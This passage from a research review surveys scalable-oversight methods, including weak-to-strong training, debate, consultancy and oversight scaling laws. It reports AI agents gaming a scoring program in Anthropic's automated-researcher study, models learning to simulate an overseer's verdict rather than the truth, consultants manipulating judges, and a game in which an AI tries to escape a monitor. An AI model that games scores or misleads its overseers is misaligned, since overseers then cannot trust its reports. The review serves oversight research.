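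Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.05 on chatbot preferences and 0.15 on the language tasks, but identifying that moment requires having the correct answers.

A student can copy many of its supervisor's mistakes and still outperform it. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the student agrees with 66 of the 70 right answers and 14 of the 30 wrong ones. The student is right on the 16 questions where it disagrees with a wrong answer, so it gets 66 + 16 = 82 right, even though it copied nearly half of the supervisor's mistakes. The two agree on 80 questions, but the supervisor got only 70 right, so at least ten of the shared answers must be wrong. Burns and colleagues often found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than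 smaller ones.

The student's own knowledge is part of the explanation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, a 2025 paper on similarity between models, examines how a student that is 60% accurate can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor that is 70% accurate, and whether the two have different knowledge. If they do, the student can learn what it lacks from the supervisor and keep its own answers elsewhere.

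What a student learns also depends on the kind of mistakes its supervisor makes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) argues that models tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. If a supervisor's mistakes are scattered, the true rule may be the simplest one that fits most of the labels. But mistakes can also follow a simple rule, such as always agreeing with the user. A student that learns this rule will match the labels better, so training encourages it.

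In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) used a simplified mathematical setting to work out which of the supervisor's errors pass to the student. Their student can use only some features of the data and fits the supervisor's labels as closely as those features allow. It therefore inherits the part of the supervisor's error that those features can express and drops the rest.

In one of their examples, every case has three features, u, z and v, each of which is +1 or −1 at random. The supervisor's labels are 2u + z + v. The student can't use v, so it learns 2u + z. The table, calculated from this example, shows the average squared error for two possible versions of the truth:

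| Truth | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

In the first row, the supervisor was right about v, so the student lost correct information by ignoring it. In the second, the supervisor was wrong about v, so ignoring it improved the student. The labels and the student are identical in both rows, so only cases with known answers can show whether training helped. The proof covers students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which is generally not true of fine-tuned language models, but it gives a reason to doubt that supervisors can be ranked by accuracy alone.

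### Ignoring bad labels

To keep the student from copying its supervisor's mistakes, Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, and the student copied far fewer mistakes. The method works when the student's confident answers are usually right, but it also reinforces answers that are confidently wrong, even if the supervisor's label was correct.

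Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead throw out labels likely to be wrong. They train a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activity, whether each of the supervisor's answers is correct, then keep only the labels with the highest predicted chance of being correct. In one test, 98% of the kept labels were correct. The 13-billion-parameter model in the earlier example reached 80.9% with this method, almost the same as its 81.2% when trained on correct answers.

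The small network has to learn from questions with known answers, though they can come from a different dataset. It became less reliable when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also can't be used on a human supervisor, whose internal activity researchers can't read. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that filtering out wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions, so the student does badly on hard ones.

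### AI agents look for better methods

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, searched for such remedies by proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. The supervisor was an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to choose the better of two chatbot replies. Burns and colleagues had recovered only about a tenth of the gap on a very similar task.

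Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The AI agents reached 0.97 after five more days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000. Their best method also reached 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, about twice the PGR of the best human-tuned method on code. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on code.

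Another of the agents' methods shows why success depends on the student. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a method that weighs each weak label against the student's own prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supervisor is right 70% of the time and labels reply B as better, while the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better. The combined probability that A is better is (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63%, so the method chooses A. If the student gives A only a 55% chance, the combined probability is 34%, and the method keeps the supervisor's label.

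This method had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels, as in the 55% case. Wen and colleagues suspect that their method of asking for those preferences was too simple, and that letting the model reason first might have helped.

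The two accounts differ on which method this trial tested. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as the one that scored 0.78. If the technical account is right, neither account reports a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

The agents also cheated in ways that no researcher had predicted. They could submit answers to a scoring program as often as they liked, so an agent could change one answer and see whether the score went up. On mathematics, one agent skipped the supervisor and had the student choose the most common answer. On code, another ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. The good result on mathematics suggests that the best method wasn't just exploiting the chat questions.

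But even an honest search used a score calculated from the correct answers, which someone overseeing work that nobody can check would not have. They would have to choose a method on tasks with known answers and hope that it still worked on theirs. The drop from 0.97 on chat to 0.47 on code shows how much worse a method can do on a different kind of task.

### Learning the truth or the overseer's opinion

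A student that copies some of its supervisor's mistakes may still be trying to do the task. The greater worry is that a model learns to predict the overseer's verdict instead. Harris and colleagues use two terms that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2021. A "direct translator" reports what the model has worked out about the world, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the evidence they can see.

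A model that answers truthfully and one that simulates the overseer give the same answer whenever the overseer is right, but training favours the simulator when the overseer is wrong. If an overseer judges 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the truthful model will win approval 90% of the time and a perfect simulator will win it every time. Training on fallible human approval can also make wrong answers more convincing, a danger that Wen, Zhong and colleagues investigated in 2024.

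More accurate feedback reduces the simulator's advantage but doesn't rule out the simulator. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a model answers questions about the weather from a station's report. Suppose its developers check the answers against the same report. While the instruments work, the direct translator and the simulator give the same answers and get full marks. Then the wind gauge jams at zero, but the other readings suggest a gale. The direct translator answers that it is windy, while the simulator answers that there is no wind, because the developers will read that in the report.

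Friedl and colleagues prove that no training based only on feedback about a model's behavior can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training might still produce an honest model most of the time. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that examine a model's internal workings, as Hubinger proposed for amplification.

The weak-to-strong experiments may make this problem look easier than it is. Burns and colleagues point out that their large models probably had no existing representation of a smaller model's mistakes, whereas future models will have learned a great deal about human mistakes and could find them easier to imitate. Their models were also trained on plenty of human work at the level the tasks required. A model's knowledge may be harder to bring out when no person has written it down. Neither Burns's experiments nor Anthropic's used people as the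 weak supervisors, although Burns and colleagues suggested trying labels from eight-year-olds.

Harris and colleagues tried to build the difference between the overseer's judgments and the truth into the training. They had a model check users' answers to one-digit sums. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and wrongly accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible an imaginary evaluator was, which the prompt described. After training, they described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, a level the model had never seen.

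The model then wrongly agreed with users 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after the same training without descriptions. Its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5%. These are averages over nine training runs, three of which failed to overcome the model's habit of agreeing.

In a second experiment, a model asked to be unbiased gave even-handed answers 82.0% of the time. After training on politically slanted articles, that rate fell to 49.8%. When the training also included descriptions of the articles' slant, it fell only to 64.8%, so the descriptions prevented less than half of the damage. Shuffling the descriptions removed the benefit, which shows that they had to be accurate. Developers can describe a bias they know about, but an overseer who can't tell which of their judgements are wrong wouldn't know what to write.

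## The same protocols across many tasks

The best training method that Anthropic's AI agents found for chat replies was only half as effective on code. Most oversight experiments couldn't reveal a drop like this, because they use one or two tasks. A protocol may have to work on new subjects (chemistry instead of short stories), on harder items in the same subject, or with a stronger model than the one in the experiment. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. Debate could help judges with both stories and chemistry and still fail once the debaters are good enough at misleading the judges.

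### People and AI in 106 experiments

The broadest evidence on new subjects comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments. The experiments measured how well people and an AI each did a task alone and how well they did it together. They date from 2020 to mid-2023, and few used generative AI.

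Because the experiments used different measures, the researchers converted all 370 results to a common scale, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Suppose people working with an AI average 70 points, the AI alone averages 74 and the standard deviation is 16. Then g is (70 − 74)/16, or −0.25.

People working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.39 to −0.07). The first figure may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments showing such gains were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the second.

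The loss depended on the task and on who was better at it:

| Type of result | Gain over the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

This is bad news for oversight, because a person usually has to decide whether to accept the work of an AI that is better at the task. The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be zero, but it differs significantly from the loss on decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that people can leave to the AI. In most decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person made the final choice.

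People who are good at a task may be better at knowing when to trust the AI. One research team used the same experimental design for three tasks, including classifying birds and detecting fake hotel reviews, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers and score 73%.

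If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. Someone who always knew which to believe would then have scored 14 or 15 percentage points higher than the better of the two on either task. But a person who is right 55% of the time about whether a review is fake is mostly guessing, and can't tell which guesses are right.

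These averages cover very different experiments. Sampling error explains almost none of the variation in their results, so −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular task. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. People working with AI gained 0.53 over people alone and lost 0.35 compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, although only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so some figures may be wrong. Still, the close agreement with the earlier results suggests that the loss isn't limited to older kinds of AI. Teams that divided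 the work between person and AI did better, but the analysis can't show that dividing it was the cause.

### When a model plays the person

Testing one protocol on many tasks with human judges would be slow and expensive, so researchers often use a weaker model instead. In the sandwiching design that Bowman and colleagues described, people try to get reliable work from a model that knows more than they do. Artificial sandwiching replaces the people with a small model.

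The substitution is informative only if the larger model has useful knowledge but can't be relied on to share it. If it were reliable, the small model could copy its answers. Debate meets this condition because one debater has to defend a wrong answer. For protocols without an opponent, researchers need another way to make the assistant unreliable. In chess, they could have it recommend mostly good moves and occasionally a losing one that looks sound to a weak player. This would let them control how often it misled the player, but learning to ignore occasional bad advice may be easier than overseeing an AI that pursues its own aims.

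Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether people can convey what they want from an AI and notice if they don't get it, as they must when they ask for an essay. Researchers could imitate this situation by giving the small model a goal that the large one can't see, then testing whether the large model achieves it.

Even a well-designed model stand-in for a person can't show how people would behave. A model doesn't tire after reading a hundred transcripts, and it doesn't learn from one case to the next unless researchers train it or show it earlier cases. So it can't show whether people would learn an assistant's habits, or whether people using a new protocol would have the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues suspected. Models also have biases of their own, which may hide a protocol's strengths or exaggerate its weaknesses. Results from models are most useful for deciding which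 protocols to try on people.

### Debate on nine tasks

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test at Google DeepMind in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Each question had two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for the answers, and four models served as judges, ranging from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

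| Task | Debate compared with assigned consultancy | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Three tasks with a text hidden from the judge | Better | Better, except with the weakest judge |
| Five tasks with no hidden text | Better | Mixed |
| One task with images | Better | No significant difference |

An appendix implies that debate's lead over consultancy was not significant on the image task. The lead held up on the other eight tasks, which included reading, science and logic.

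Debate's advantage over giving the judge no help was much less general. It was clear when debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but letting the judge read the text worked better still. Without a hidden text, debate made GPT-3.5 a more accurate judge and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate, though Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it was no less capable than the debaters.

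PrOntoQA, one of the tasks without a hidden text, shows how debate can fail when the judge lacks a skill. Its questions ask what follows from a list of statements, for instance whether a cat called Fae is a herbivore. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on these questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the real flaw. The judge had all the information it needed but couldn't tell which argument was sound.

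Several possible improvements made little difference. Judges did no better after three rounds than after one, and they did no better when debaters chose the most persuasive of four drafts. Giving judges six worked examples didn't significantly improve their judgements. Judges often favoured an answer because of its position, and did so more in debates than in other protocols.

The researchers also compared debate with open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. Gemini chose correctly on 88% of questions with hidden texts, 84% of those without and 71% of those with images. Judges in open consultancies were about equally convinced by right and wrong choices. When one debater chose an answer and another argued against it, judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones.

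Open consultancy was still more accurate overall on the hidden texts, because right choices were far more common than wrong ones. But a judge who accepts right and wrong answers equally often is useless for training, because the model gains nothing by being right. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider debate the safer source of feedback, though they didn't train any models with it.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

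Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong measure. A judge who believes whatever a model chooses to argue will be very accurate if the model is usually honest, but wouldn't notice if it began to lie. Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better a model does by defending the truth:

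agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after a model has defended it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after a model has defended that one. They come from separate sessions, so they needn't add up to 1. If they are 80% and 60%, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. The difference is zero for a judge who believes everything, because lying to that judge works as well as honesty.

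For their experiment, the researchers used a version based on squared errors, which works out to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)). The last column of the table converts their results back into the gap between the two probabilities:

| Protocol | Score | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 | 62 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 | 61 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 |
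| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 |

Debate rewarded honesty most, but only slightly more than having the judge answer alone and rewarding the model for agreeing with that answer. Consultancy did far worse than showing the judge a single argument, which the researchers attribute to the consultant manipulating the judge while answering questions. The instructions may also have contributed, since only the consultants' prompt said it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct.

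These results compare many protocols on a single task, 100 grade-school math problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, so they don't show that the ranking would hold on new subjects. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also point out that an average can hide rare disasters, and suggest measuring each protocol's worst cases.

### Harder questions

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative to debate on three sets of difficult questions, GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate disciplines, and Humanity's Last Exam is harder still.

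Two models first answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or have taken five turns. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives a verdict. In debate, by contrast, neither model may change its answer.

The researchers tried two pairs of advisers and two weak judges, and used only the 620 questions on which exactly one adviser was right at the start. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the pairs and judges:

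| | GPQA | SuperGPQA | Humanity's Last Exam | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 24 | 17 | 17 | 20 |
| Debate | 57 | 52 | 38 | 49 |
| Two separate arguments | 56 | 59 | 55 | 57 |
| Disagreement resolution | 71 | 66 | 49 | 62 |
| Better adviser alone | 63 | 69 | 62 | 65 |

Debate was no more accurate overall than choosing at random between the two advisers' answers, and less accurate than showing the judge two arguments that didn't respond to each other. Disagreement resolution beat debate on all three sets. But it was less accurate than the separate arguments on Humanity's Last Exam, and slightly less accurate overall than always accepting the better adviser's first answer.

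Most of the fall on the hardest set came from one pair, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which averaged 38%. The other pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, averaged 61%. The comparison isn't a clean test of difficulty because the subjects also differ, and because selecting questions that one adviser got right excluded those that both got wrong.

The judge contributed very little. The advisers reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it almost never objected when both were wrong. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are trying to find the truth, so their protocol is better suited to getting good answers from honest models than to catching dishonest ones. The protocol's advantage over debate disappeared with stronger judges, which did about 3 points better with debate.

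Another approach is to train a model with reliable supervision on easy items and hope that what it learns carries over to hard ones. The novel-summarizing experiment was somewhat encouraging, since feedback on only the early parts of books worked about as well as feedback at every level. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) applies the idea to detecting AI-written text. A supervisor trained on longer texts, which are easier to classify, improves the training labels for the detector. Researchers can test such a detector on texts of known origin.

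Supervision can also fail because the new items differ from those the supervisor learned on, even if they are no harder. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several weak supervisors and tries to identify which are reliable on the new data.

There may be no dependable way to check the hard items in open-ended research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues against assuming that skill on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to such work. The paper attributes models' good writing to training on similar tasks with human feedback or AI self-critique, not transfer from mathematics and code. If that is right, good writing is little evidence of easy-to-hard generalisation, and developers would still need good feedback on the research itself.

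### Stronger models

The experiments with model judges give some reason to think debate won't get worse as debaters improve. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate, mainly on questions with hidden texts, though the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters had more to gain from honesty, while consultancy showed no consistent trend. But the debaters in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and developers had trained many of them to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers.

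Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the gap between overseer and AI directly. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((AI's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

Each model had a general rating, based on people's votes on which chatbot's reply they preferred, and separate ratings for its skill as overseer and as opponent in each game. An overseer rated 400 points below the AI would win one game in eleven. The researchers expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until it was capable enough to play, then rise with general ability, and level off once it had mastered the game. General ability could therefore matter a great deal in one game and hardly at all in another.

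In debate, the judge was the overseer and won by choosing the right answer. On three of the four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On the fourth, the capability of the judge or the debater made little difference. The other games included Mafia, in which five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy, and a war game in which a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company.

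The researchers used these trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the AI's general rating was 400 points higher than the overseer's. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia and 9.4% for the war game. Debate looks much better only because a judge who guesses will be right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. Stronger debaters were no more misleading, so debate's poor result seems to come mainly from the judge's weakness.

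These estimates already assume the overseer can use intermediate models. A trusted model checks one slightly stronger than itself, which then checks the next, up to the strongest. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best odds of success for each game, but their experiments tested only single steps. They warn that in a real chain, errors at one step could affect the next, since a model that wrongly passed its check would then check the next one.
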